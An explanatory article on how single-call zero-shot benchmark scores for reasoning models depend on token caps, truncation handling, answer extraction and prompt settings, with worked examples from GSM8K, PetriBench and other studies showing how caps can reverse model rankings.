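# Testing reasoning models with one zero-shot call: how token limits and prompt wording change the score

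## What is measured when a reasoning model answers each question once?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Language models read and produce text in tokens, which are often only parts of words. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out reasoning, called the thinking phase, before it gives a final answer.

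Many published scores for reasoning models come from single-call zero-shot evaluation. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples. "Single-call" means that the testing software, called the harness, sends each question once and grades the response, with no tools, retries or voting over several answers. The harness also writes the prompt, sets the limits, extracts the answer from the response and computes the score, so the score depends on both the model and the harness.

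### One problem, from prompt to mark

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The task is to work out how much she makes per day.

The harness first adds instructions to the problem. In Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, one public implementation of the test, the prompt begins with an instruction to work step by step and end with a line containing "ANSWER:" and the result. It repeats the instruction about the last line after the question. This implementation also puts ten solved problems first by default, so a zero-shot test requires switching them off. EvalScope, another harness, follows the problem with a single instruction to reason step by step and put the final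 answer in a LaTeX box.

The model then starts producing tokens. In the thinking phase, it might work out that 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs are left to sell and that 9 × 2 = 18. Writing out steps helped well before reasoning models existed. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer directly, it solved 5.2% of the problems, compared with 20.6% when it wrote its working first.

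The provider determines how much of a model's thinking the tester can see. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, compared eight reasoning models on the US law school admission test, one question per call. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only a summary of their thinking. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking returned all of it in a separate field. The smaller QwQ-32B wrote it between tags in the same text as the answer, so the harness has to separate the two.

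Thinking also counts toward the token cap, the largest number of tokens the software lets the model produce in one response. A reasoning model can use most of those tokens before it reaches the final answer (Verma, 2026, *Inference for Reasoning Models*). The model normally isn't given the cap, so it cannot plan around it.

The response ends after the final answer, here "ANSWER: 18", and a field called the stop reason records why it ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists "end_turn" for a response that the model finished and "max_tokens" for one that hit the cap. The equivalents in Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* are "STOP" and "MAX_TOKENS". A response that hits the cap arrives with no error message, so a harness that doesn't check the stop reason will mark an incomplete response as if it were complete.

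A program called the answer extractor then finds the "ANSWER:" line, takes the 18 and compares it with the stored answer. They match, so the problem counts as right. An extractor that looked only for a LaTeX box would find nothing in the same response and could fail a correct solution. The harness repeats the whole process for each of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, and the score is the share of right answers.

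### The settings behind the score

*PetriBench*, which Koussios, Jäger and colleagues published in September 2026, illustrates what a tester has to decide. It has 4,800 questions about Petri nets, diagrams in which counters move between places according to fixed rules. (Researchers also call the counters tokens, but they are unrelated to text tokens.) A typical question is whether a net can get stuck, or how few moves will bring a given number of counters to a given place. Every answer is an integer or a true/false value, so a program can mark it.

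| Setting | What it controls | Choice in PetriBench |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions ahead of the question | The rules of Petri nets and definitions of the terms |
| Question template | The words and layout around each question | The task, a numbered list of steps, then the net as plain text |
| Answer-format instruction | The form the answer must take | Reasoning, then "Final Answer:" with an integer or True/False |
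| Token cap | The longest possible response | 128,000 tokens, or the provider's maximum if lower |
| Effort setting | How long the model thinks, where the provider offers the control | The default, plus other levels for some leading models |
| Temperature | How much chance enters the choice of each token | The default for each model, 1.0 or 0.7 |
| Extractor | Which part of the response the harness marks | The value after "Final Answer:", or failing that the last standalone value of the right type |

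The harness sends each question on its own, without solved examples, conversation history or tools, and keeps one response. It retries only when the connection to the provider fails. A response with no readable answer counts as wrong, and one cut off at the token limit counts as correct only if it already contains the correct answer in readable form.

Other testers choose different settings, even for simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public harnesses that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. People would report the result from any of the four as "the GPQA-Diamond score", but only two tell the model to think step by step. One always sends a system prompt, one sends it only to certain models, and the other two send none. The default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0.

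Readers can rarely find out which testing choices produced a published score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 public results and checked whether the records gave the settings needed to repeat the test. The token cap was missing from 95.6% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the temperature from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported a score. The outside parties filled in 16.6% of the required fields on average, and the developers filled in none.

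These figures probably overstate somewhat how often settings go unreported. Much of the collection comes from leaderboards and automatic converters, so it may miss a setting that a developer mentions only in the appendix of a paper. But papers omit settings too. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gives the paper behind SWE-bench, a test built on real software bugs, half marks for disclosing settings. The SWE-bench paper names the sampling method and the number of attempts, but not the random seed or the date of the test.

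A score reported without its settings can still be accurate. When Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs, most of them agreed closely. But when two scores differ and the settings are missing, readers cannot tell whether the models or the settings caused the difference.

### Why testers ask only once

Cost is the most obvious reason to ask each question only once. The PetriBench evaluations covered 36 combinations of model and effort setting and cost about $26,000 at standard prices. Eight responses per question would have cost about eight times as much. Epoch AI notes that testers usually run a benchmark like GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results, but it did only four runs in its own comparison of providers to save money.

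The design is also simple to build and explain, and it looks fair because every model gets the same questions under the same rules. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, promises "identical conditions" and a zero-shot prompt, but it sets a separate token cap for each reasoning model, at the maximum the model's developer allows. PetriBench does much the same, with caps ranging from 128,000 tokens for most of the leading models to 8,192 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B.

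Setting the same token limit for every model would not obviously be fairer. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, uses a limit of five tokens for multiple-choice questions. That is enough for a model that replies with a letter, but a model that has to reason first would be cut off before it answered.

A single call also leaves out much of how people use these models. They try again when an answer looks wrong, they let the model run code or search, and some systems generate many answers and choose among them. Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 solutions per problem and had a second model pick the most promising, which raised scores about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The gain may be smaller with reasoning models. Ku took a majority vote over five answers and found no meaningful improvement, though the leading models in that study already scored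 above 96%, which left little room for a vote to help.

For programming, at least, the tools a model is given can affect its score. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, changing the software that gives the model its tools and prompts moved results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A single-call score does not measure this effect.

### The recurring benchmarks, and how precise they are

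Four benchmarks turn up again and again in research on test settings:

- GSM8K has 1,319 test problems of two to eight steps, which a bright middle-school student should be able to solve.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics.
- GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, written so that a web search is little help.
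- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong high-school students with whole-number answers; testers usually take the two papers of one year, 30 questions in all.

The best models score close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues cite a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on MATH-500, and Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA-Diamond but includes none of the four benchmarks in its current main index. They are still useful for studying how test settings affect scores, because the answers are short and a program can mark them.

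Differences between scores are in percentage points. A rise from 74% to 80% is six percentage points, although the number of correct answers rises by about 8%.

Whether a six-point difference reflects more than chance depends on the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval is a range around a score, built by a method that would capture the true score in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The true score is what the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For a share p of right answers on n questions, the interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a score of 80%, that gives about ±2 points on GSM8K, ±3.5 on MATH-500, ±5.6 on GPQA-Diamond and ±14 on AIME. The formula is crude for AIME's 30 questions, but it correctly shows that chance can produce large differences there. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss model on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures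 and got averages from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, it could not distinguish that spread from chance.

A comparison is more precise when both conditions use the same questions, because a question that both get right cannot favour either. McNemar's test, which Ku used, counts only the questions on which the two conditions disagree. Suppose prompt A gets 160 of 200 questions right and prompt B gets 150, with 12 questions that only A got right and 2 that only B did. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. The same totals could also come from 40 questions that only A got right and 30 that only B did, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 28% of the time. The gap is five points in both cases, but there is much reason to believe it reflects a real difference only in the first.

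Koussios and colleagues also made a paired comparison, running GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort on the same quarter of PetriBench with and without an explicit request to reason step by step. The score was 1.75 points higher without the request, with a 95% interval from −1.33 to +4.83 obtained by resampling the shared questions 10,000 times. The data are therefore consistent with no effect, but also with a four-point gain from leaving the request out.

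### Three things a score may be taken to mean

Readers take a benchmark score to show what a model can do at all, what it does within a given limit, or what it does with default settings. These can differ widely. On the hard questions in PetriBench, where guessing earns about 25%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.3% at medium effort, 59.8% at high and 77.8% at the next level up. Someone who saw only the medium-effort score might conclude that the model can barely do the task.

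When a single call is used to test what a model can do at all, a high score on questions that are hard to guess shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may come from the model or from any setting in the table above. The tester has to try more generous conditions before attributing a low score to the model. Epoch AI similarly says that, in tests with tools, a standard setup is usually enough to compare models, but finding the limits of the best models requires the best products built around them.

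Default behaviour matters most to people who will use a model without changing its settings. A test measures it only if the tester leaves the effort setting, temperature and system prompt at their defaults. PetriBench keeps the default temperatures but uses its own system prompt and varies the effort, so its scores come closest to measuring performance within a stated limit.

The token limit can be tight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 32.4% on the easy PetriBench questions at medium effort, with a cap of 16,000 tokens. Epoch AI found that the same model needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA-Diamond, and it dropped providers that allowed fewer. PetriBench is a different test and may require less thinking, so the low score could still reflect the model's ability. Counting how many responses ended at the cap would show whether the limit was a problem.

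## What happens to a score when the token limit cuts answers off?

The effect of a token cap follows from a short calculation, as long as the model cannot see the cap and the harness marks every truncated response as wrong. Let L be the number of tokens a response needs to reach its final answer if nothing stops it. L differs between questions, and also between two attempts at one question when chance enters the choice of tokens. At a cap of b tokens, a response earns a mark only if it is short enough and its answer is right:

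score at cap b = P(L ≤ b and the answer is correct)

Suppose a model's responses to five questions would need 200, 400, 700, 1,500 and 6,000 tokens, and only the 700-token response ends in a wrong answer. The model scores 20% at a limit of 256 tokens, 40% at 512, 40% at 1,024, 60% at 2,048 and 80% at 8,192.

Raising the token limit can't lower the score of a model that doesn't know the limit. The model writes the same text under a low limit as under a high one, until the low limit cuts it off. Every response that fits into 512 tokens also fits into 1,024, with the same answer. If the score falls after a tester raises the limit, something else must have caused the fall.

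A higher cap could lower the score by chance, since two runs can draw different responses. The extractor could also be responsible. If it accepts a number from unfinished text, it may pick up the right value at a low cap, while at a higher cap the model continues and replaces that value with a wrong one. Finally, if a service sets the length of the thinking phase from the cap, a higher cap produces a different response rather than more of the same one. L then depends on b, and the argument no longer holds.

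### One model under caps from 8 to 4,096 tokens

Verma measured this curve for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The thinking phase was off, and the model always chose the most likely next token. Verma varied only the cap, keeping the same prompts and extraction rules. A second sweep tested caps up to 4,096 tokens and also measured how many tokens the model used.

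| Token cap | Truncation rate (first sweep) | Score (first sweep) | Score (second sweep) | Mean tokens used (second sweep) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% | – | – |
| 16 | 100.0% | 1.36% | – | – |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% | – | – |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% | – | – |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% | 51.55% | 235.0 |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% | 91.96% | 286.3 |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% | 93.25% | 290.4 |
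| 2,048 | – | – | 93.25% | 290.7 |
| 4,096 | – | – | 93.18% | 293.3 |

Raising the token limit from 8 to 1,024 increased the number of problems the model got right from 1 to 1,229. Nearly all of the increase came between 128 and 512 tokens, because most responses end in that range.

Verma also compared caps of 256 and 1,024 tokens problem by problem on 512 of the questions. The higher cap turned 197 wrong answers into right ones and no right answers into wrong ones, as the formula predicts.

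Raising the cap beyond the plateau, from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, changed only seven of the 1,319 final answers. One correct answer became wrong, and no wrong answer became right. In the first sweep only about three responses had hit the 1,024 cap, so the cap probably doesn't explain all seven changes. Verma found in a separate test that this model can produce different text for the same prompt when the server batches it with other prompts, even with no randomness in the choice of tokens. That would be enough to change an answer or two.

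The plateau at 512 to 1,024 tokens is specific to this model and these prompts, so other testers can't assume it applies to theirs. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on the same 1,319 problems, also with thinking off. At a cap of 256 it scored 87.5%, against 51.55% in Verma's test, and only 11.2% of its responses hit the cap. At 512 the scores were close, at 93.1% and 92.04%. The prompts are the most likely reason for the gap at 256, since the responses Nie and colleagues got at that cap averaged 146 tokens and Verma's averaged 235. If anything in a prompt makes responses longer, which can include an instruction to answer in JSON, the model needs a higher cap to reach the same score.

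Truncation affects the score much more when the thinking phase is on. When Verma turned it on with a cap of 256 tokens, the thinking used all 256, so every response was cut off before any answer text and the score was 8.4%. In tests by Nie and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored lower with thinking on than with it off until the cap reached 2,048 tokens. By then it was using an average of 744 tokens per problem, compared with 153 with thinking off. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it scored 54.8% with thinking on at a cap of 2,048 tokens and 71.0% at 4,096.

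A model's typical response length is a poor guide to the token cap it needs, because some responses are far longer than the rest. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, collected 30 responses to each MATH-500 problem from each of three models, with a cap of 65,536 tokens. One model, NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, scored 96.1%. Its median response took 2,249 tokens, but one in a hundred took more than 22,804. A cap of 2,048 would have cut off at least half of its responses, so it could have scored no more than 50%.

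A token limit lowers the score because the model can't see the limit and is cut off before it finishes its answer, not because shorter answers are worse in themselves. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lowered the cap for Qwen3-4B from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 on four sets of maths problems. The average score fell from 62.4% to 31.94%, and 93.3% of responses hit the cap. Two versions of the same model trained to reason more briefly also used about 2,000 tokens per response, but they scored 61.0% and 62.3% because they had learned to finish their answers in fewer tokens.

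### Marks for unfinished text

In the table above, every response at 8, 16 and 64 tokens hit the cap, yet the scores are above zero. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses finished but the score was 51.55%, so truncated responses must have contributed at least 10.75 points.

Some cut-off responses are still marked fairly. Verma noticed that the model sometimes writes its answer after the expected marker and then keeps writing. If the token limit falls after the answer, it removes only surplus text, so L in the formula counts tokens only up to the answer.

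Other marks are harder to defend. With thinking on and a cap of 256 tokens, Verma's model produced no answer text, so the 8.4% it scored must come from values the extractor found in unfinished reasoning. Nie and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark with the same settings and reported 18.0%. Their extractor looks for a LaTeX box, then for a phrase that announces a final answer, and if it finds neither, it takes the last number in the text. Only 1.4% of their responses finished, all of them correct, so the other 16.6 points came from truncated responses. The two scores differ by 9.6 points, although the model had hardly begun to answer in either test.

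Nie and colleagues extend the formula to cover such cases. If F is the share of responses that finish, a is the accuracy of the finished ones and u is the accuracy the extractor credits to the truncated ones, then

score at cap b = F × a + (1 − F) × u

With thinking on and a 512-token limit, 37.4% of responses finished, and 99.0% of those were right. The extractor also found a right answer in 31.8% of the truncated responses. Together these give 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%, which matches the observed score. A harness that marked every truncated response wrong would have given the same responses a score of 37.0%.

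The equation is true by definition, but it is useful for planning. Nie and colleagues drew 20 random samples of 50 GSM8K problems, measured response lengths and accuracies on each, and used them to predict scores on the full set at different caps. The typical error was about 3.5 points. A tester can therefore run a small pilot with a high token limit to estimate roughly how much a cap will lower the score.

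### Bounds on the score without a cap

When truncated responses count as wrong, a score s with a truncation rate t is compatible with a score anywhere from s to s + t without the cap. Suppose a model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly, answers 15 incorrectly and hits the cap on the other 30. Its published score is 55%, but without the cap it could score anywhere from 55%, if all 30 truncated responses would have ended in wrong answers, to 85%, if all 30 would have ended in right ones.

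Asking more questions reduces sampling error and narrows a confidence interval, but this range stays 30 points wide if 30% of responses still hit the cap. When the ranges of two models overlap, the test may not show which would score higher with enough tokens to finish.

In Verma's figures, the score at 512 tokens was 92.04% with 3.0% of answers truncated, so it could have been as high as 95.04% without truncation. The scores at higher limits were between 93.18% and 93.25%, within that range. At 1,024 tokens, the range is only 0.2 points wide.

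At 256 tokens the sum is 51.55 + 59.2, or 110.75%, which is impossible as a score. A total above 100% is a sign that the harness gives marks for unfinished text. The results for Qwen3-4B at 2,048 tokens add up to about 125%, so the scorer apparently credited many truncated responses there too. In such cases the upper bound is the score plus the share of responses that were both truncated and marked wrong, which a tester can only work out from the individual responses.

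The score may not reach the top of the range even without a token limit. In Chen's test, only 31 of 45,000 responses reached the cap of 65,536 tokens, and 25 of those were repeating the same passage. A response stuck in a loop has no final answer at any length, so its L is infinite.

### Why a score over finished responses flatters a model

Leaving out truncated responses and scoring only the rest usually overestimates the uncapped score, because hard questions tend to need more tokens and so are more likely to be cut off. In the example with 100 questions, this method divides 55 by 70 and gives 78.6%. That would be a good estimate if the model would have done as well on the 30 questions it didn't finish as it did on the other 70.

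Results from Nie and colleagues show how much scoring only finished answers can inflate accuracy as the token limit shrinks. With thinking on and enough room to finish nearly every problem, Qwen3-8B scores roughly 93%, about the same as with thinking off. At a cap of 512 tokens, it got 99.0% of its finished answers right. At 256, it finished only about 18 of 1,319 problems and got all of them right.

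Excluding cut-off answers distorts comparisons between models even more, because each model is then scored on a different set of questions. A long-winded model that finishes only the easiest third of a test can score higher than one that finishes every question but gets a few hard ones wrong.

### One cap, several limits

So far, "the cap" has meant a limit on the total length of thinking and answer together, which is how it works when testers run an open-weight model on their own machines. What the cap covers can vary when they use a provider's API.

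In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems to 38 models through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards each request to a company hosting the model. In the pilot, the same 8,000-token cap restricted Gemini 3.1 Pro much more than Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent. Gemini hit the cap on three of six calls because its hidden thinking counts toward it. Grok's thinking does not count, so it returned more than 20,000 tokens on some calls and still finished normally.

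The company hosting a model may impose its own lower cap. For DeepSeek R1, Akimitsu found one host that stopped responses at 4,096 tokens and another that allowed about 16,000. OpenRouter spreads requests across hosts by default, so two identical requests to R1 could have very different token limits. R1 reasons longest on the hardest problems, so the stricter host would cut off its answers to those problems.

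For the main study, Akimitsu raised the requested cap to 32,000 tokens. For twelve models, Akimitsu also blocked hosts that allowed fewer tokens when another host allowed more. For another model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, no host offered more than about 16,000. So the requested cap, which a paper would normally report, is not always the cap that applied. The stop reason is better evidence of whether a response was cut off.

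Akimitsu also points out that a low cap saves little money, since providers charge for the tokens a model produces, not for the maximum allowed. Verma's second sweep supports this, as average use rose by 2.9 tokens when the cap went from 1,024 to 4,096. The exception is the rare response that never stops. In Chen's test of Llama-3.3-70B, only 6 of 15,000 responses reached the cap, but the last 11 requests took up 53.9% of the running time. Chen had planned to test a fourth model, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, but gave up after three hours because long responses had slowed the run to about one finished request per minute.

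### GPT-5 and binary addition

Truncation can also affect large models with higher token limits. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to add pairs of binary numbers from 8 to 128 digits long, with 128 pairs of each length. They used four digit layouts and counted an answer as right only if every digit was right. Each prompt included three solved examples, so the test was not zero-shot, but each question got a single call.

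With the effort setting at medium, between 3% and 25% of the responses ran out of tokens, depending on the format. In three of the four formats, truncation was most common at middle lengths, so accuracy dipped there and was higher again for some longer numbers, instead of falling steadily with length. This is consistent with the formula, which implies that the score cannot fall as the cap rises but doesn't cover how it changes as the problems grow. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve might think GPT-5 has particular trouble with middle-sized numbers.

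Altabaa and colleagues counted truncated responses as wrong, and report that leaving them out would raise accuracy by up to 58 points at the middle lengths. Leaving out truncated responses cannot raise accuracy by more points than the percentage of responses that were truncated, so at least 58% of responses must have hit the cap at the length with the largest increase. The overall truncation rate of 25% or less doesn't show this, which is a good reason to report truncation separately for each level of difficulty.

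They called a task solved if accuracy reached 90% at the largest size. Every task gets the same grade under either way of counting, so their main conclusion holds. However, the shape of the accuracy curve at smaller sizes depends heavily on which way is used.

### Count as wrong, exclude or rerun

Chen and the GPT-5 study both count truncated responses as wrong, which is the simplest policy. It suits a test of what a model delivers within a stated limit, because a user with that limit would get no answer either. But it underestimates what the model can do at all, by at most the truncation rate. This bias is negligible in Chen, where the worst-affected model had 16 of 15,000 responses truncated, which lowers its score by at most about 0.1 points. The bias would be serious for GPT-5 at the middle lengths.

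Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, excluded truncated responses from their scores. They tested 16 open-weight models on chains of if-then rules, using consumer graphics cards, and argued that counting truncated responses as wrong would mix up a model's ability with the limits of the hardware. They report the excluded cases separately, but excluding them affects the results. A model "breaks" in their test at the first chain length where its accuracy falls below 95%. On chains of 128 rules, gpt-oss:20b finished 18 of 20 trials and got all 18 right, so they record no breaking point. If they had counted the two truncated trials as wrong, its accuracy would be 90% and it would break at 128. At the same length, phi-4-reasoning-plus has a perfect score based on only 3 of 20 trials. Most of the other 17 were lost because the prompts were too long for the space its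 settings allowed. Three correct answers out of three are compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 44%.

A study that excludes responses can at least exclude them in pairs. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave models the same editing tasks with and without a stray comment from the user. When the response to either version was truncated or otherwise unusable, they dropped that pair from the comparison. Both sides were therefore compared on the same tasks, so neither gained an advantage from dropping harder ones. The result still covers only tasks short enough to finish.

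Rerunning truncated responses with a higher token limit comes closest to measuring what a model can do without a cap. Akimitsu retried each truncated response up to twice, since the gateway might pick a host with a higher limit, and left it unscored if it still didn't finish. This left 133 of the 45,600 planned responses unscored. The study's main finding was that an irrelevant passage in a problem lowers accuracy by 12.3 points. Leaving out the two problems with the most truncation changes that drop to 12.8 points, so the missing responses hardly affect the result.

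Rerunning only the answers that were cut off can also bias the score. Suppose half of a model's responses to a question are short and right, and the other half are long and wrong. With a high enough cap from the start, the model would score 50% on that question. If the tester instead sets a low cap and reruns the cut-off responses at a higher one, the score rises to 75%, because the model gets a second attempt only when its first would have been wrong, and half of those second attempts are right. To avoid this, the tester can rerun every question at the higher cap and use only the second run, or continue the truncated text from where it stopped.

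Some testers make the model answer from whatever reasoning it has produced by the time it reaches the token limit. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compares ways of training small Qwen models, with a cap of 2,048 tokens. When the reasoning hits the cap, the harness adds a marker that introduces the answer and takes what the model writes next as its answer. Every question then gets an answer, but some answers rest on unfinished reasoning. On one set of maths problems, 25.7% of responses hit the cap after one kind of training and 12.5% after the other. The paper acknowledges that the comparison therefore mixes the quality of the answers with the rate of truncation.

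How to score a truncated response also depends on why it reached the token limit. If the aim is to measure ability, it makes sense to rerun a response that was still making progress. A response that had been repeating the same lines for 50,000 tokens has failed, so counting it as wrong is accurate. The only way to distinguish the two is to read the end of each truncated response, which takes a few minutes in a test with as few of them as Chen's.

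## Can the token limit decide which model ranks first?

Suppose two models, Brief and Wordy, take a 100-question test, and the harness counts truncated responses as wrong. Without a token limit, Brief would get 70 questions right and Wordy would get 90. Brief writes short solutions, but Wordy often needs more than 1,000 tokens to reach an answer.

| Token cap | Brief: finished | Brief: right | Wordy: finished | Wordy: right |
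|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 60 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| 512 | 100 | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 70 | 50 | 48 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 70 | 85 | 79 |
| 4,096 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 90 |

Brief leads by 22 points at a cap of 1,024 tokens, and Wordy leads by 9 at 2,048. The models are the same in both rows, so when a tester publishes a ranking at one cap, the choice of cap determines which model ranks first.

The better model loses first place only if the cap lowers its score by more than its uncapped lead plus any points its rival loses. Without a cap, Wordy leads Brief by 20 points. At 1,024 tokens, Wordy loses 42 points and Brief loses none, so Brief ranks first. At 2,048 tokens, Wordy loses only 11 points and stays first.

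A tester who has run the models at only one token limit can still check whether a higher limit could change the order. The runner-up can gain at most its truncation rate, the share of its responses that hit the limit. If the lead is larger than that, a higher limit can't change the order, apart from chance. Brief's 22-point lead at 1,024 tokens fails this check, because half of Wordy's responses hit the limit.

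### Four models at seven caps

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, looked for such crossings in real models. They gave four open-weight models every question in GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond at seven caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens, making one call for each combination of model, question and cap, or 56,476 in total. The harness always took the most likely next token and counted truncated responses as wrong.

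Two of the models, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.3 70B, have no separate thinking phase. The other two, Qwen-3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, are reasoning models and correspond to Wordy.

| Benchmark | Cap | First | Second | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% | Yes, p < 0.001 |
| GSM8K | 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 76.6% | No |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Qwen-3 32B, 80.2% | Yes, p < 0.001 |
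| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen-3 32B, 91.7% | Yes, p < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 21.3% | LLaMA-3 8B, 13.5% | Yes, p < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 512 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 49.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 30.0% | Yes, p < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% | Yes, p < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 67.1% | No, p = 0.11 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 256 | LLaMA-3 8B, 7.1% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 4.5% | No |
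| GPQA-Diamond | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 13.6% | Yes, p < 0.05 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50.0% | No, p = 0.89 |

The abstract reports reversals on all three benchmarks at p < 0.01. The table supports a change in first place only on GSM8K, where the 70B model clearly leads at 256 tokens and GPT-OSS clearly leads from 1,024 tokens up. Qwen rises even more steeply there, from last place with 7.7% at 256 tokens to second at 4,096. On MATH-500, the 70B model clearly leads at the lower limits, but chance could explain GPT-OSS's lead at 4,096.

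The smallest model's win on GPQA-Diamond at 512 tokens is weak evidence. Its lead has a p-value of about 0.03, but it is one of twelve such tests in the table. The model scored 21.2%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. At that token limit, the test mostly measures which model reaches an answer.

LLaMA-3.3 70B's GSM8K score may also be too low. It levels off at 77.6%, although hardly any of its responses hit the cap at 4,096 tokens, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B got about 93% in Verma's test with thinking off. The extractor accepts only an answer that follows four hash signs, so it may have marked correct solutions wrong if they ended some other way. If it did, the 70B model might roughly match GPT-OSS at a generous cap instead of trailing it by 17 points.

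Guedes de Souza and Panisson also compared the models on only the questions that all four finished. On MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, this changes which model ranks first. GPT-OSS is first over all 500 questions, with about 71%, because it finishes more often, but Qwen is first on the questions all four finished, with 86.7%. The second comparison doesn't settle which model is more able, though, because the questions that all four finish tend to be easier.

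Even the highest token limit was too low to rank Qwen on GPQA-Diamond, where 59.7% of its responses were still unfinished. Qwen got 46 of the 71 shared finished questions right (64.8%), and those 46 make up 23% of the full set. If all its unfinished responses had been completed correctly, it would have scored at least 83%, compared with the 51.0% that put GPT-OSS first.

Very low caps hide differences between models rather than reversing them. At 64 tokens, all four models score below 2% on GSM8K. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) found a similar effect on response length when it tested a modification that shortens models' thinking. With a cap of 34,000 tokens, one version cut average thinking length on GSM8K by about 10% in two of the models. At 1,024 tokens, 78% to 100% of the unmodified models' responses were unfinished, and no version changed the average length by more than 2.4%.

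### The same problem at 16,000 tokens

Newer models can run out of tokens even under much higher limits. In *Recursive Agentic Reasoning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 16,000-token budget. On 200 questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen3.6-plus never ran out and scored 66.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 38.5% and returned nothing on 34.5% of the questions. MiniMax-M3 scored 26.5% and returned nothing on 35.0%.

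Qwen leads DeepSeek by 28.2 points, which is less than DeepSeek's share of empty responses. With a higher token limit, DeepSeek could therefore score as much as 73.0% and rank first. MiniMax could reach only 61.5%, so it would still rank below Qwen.

A second result suggests that some of the missing answers would have been right. When Zhang and colleagues took a majority vote over five responses per question, DeepSeek's score rose by 13.5 points and Qwen's by 5.7. Qwen always finishes its answers and still gained from voting, so recovered answers probably account for only part of DeepSeek's gain. Qwen still led after voting, by 72.4% to 52.0%.

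### Does a higher cap make models overthink?

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also claim that a higher token limit can harm a model's reasoning. As the limit rose, between 3.6% and 25.8% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, went from right to wrong at least once. Truncation explains some of these changes, but in 1,193 pairs of responses the model finished under both limits and was right only under the lower one. They call this overthinking and describe it as a genuine reasoning failure.

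The paper's method makes that explanation very unlikely. Its prompts never mention the cap, and the harness always picks the most likely next token, so a response that finished under a low cap should be identical under a higher one. If it differs, something other than the cap must have changed. This is an inference from the method section, and the paper does not report it as a finding.

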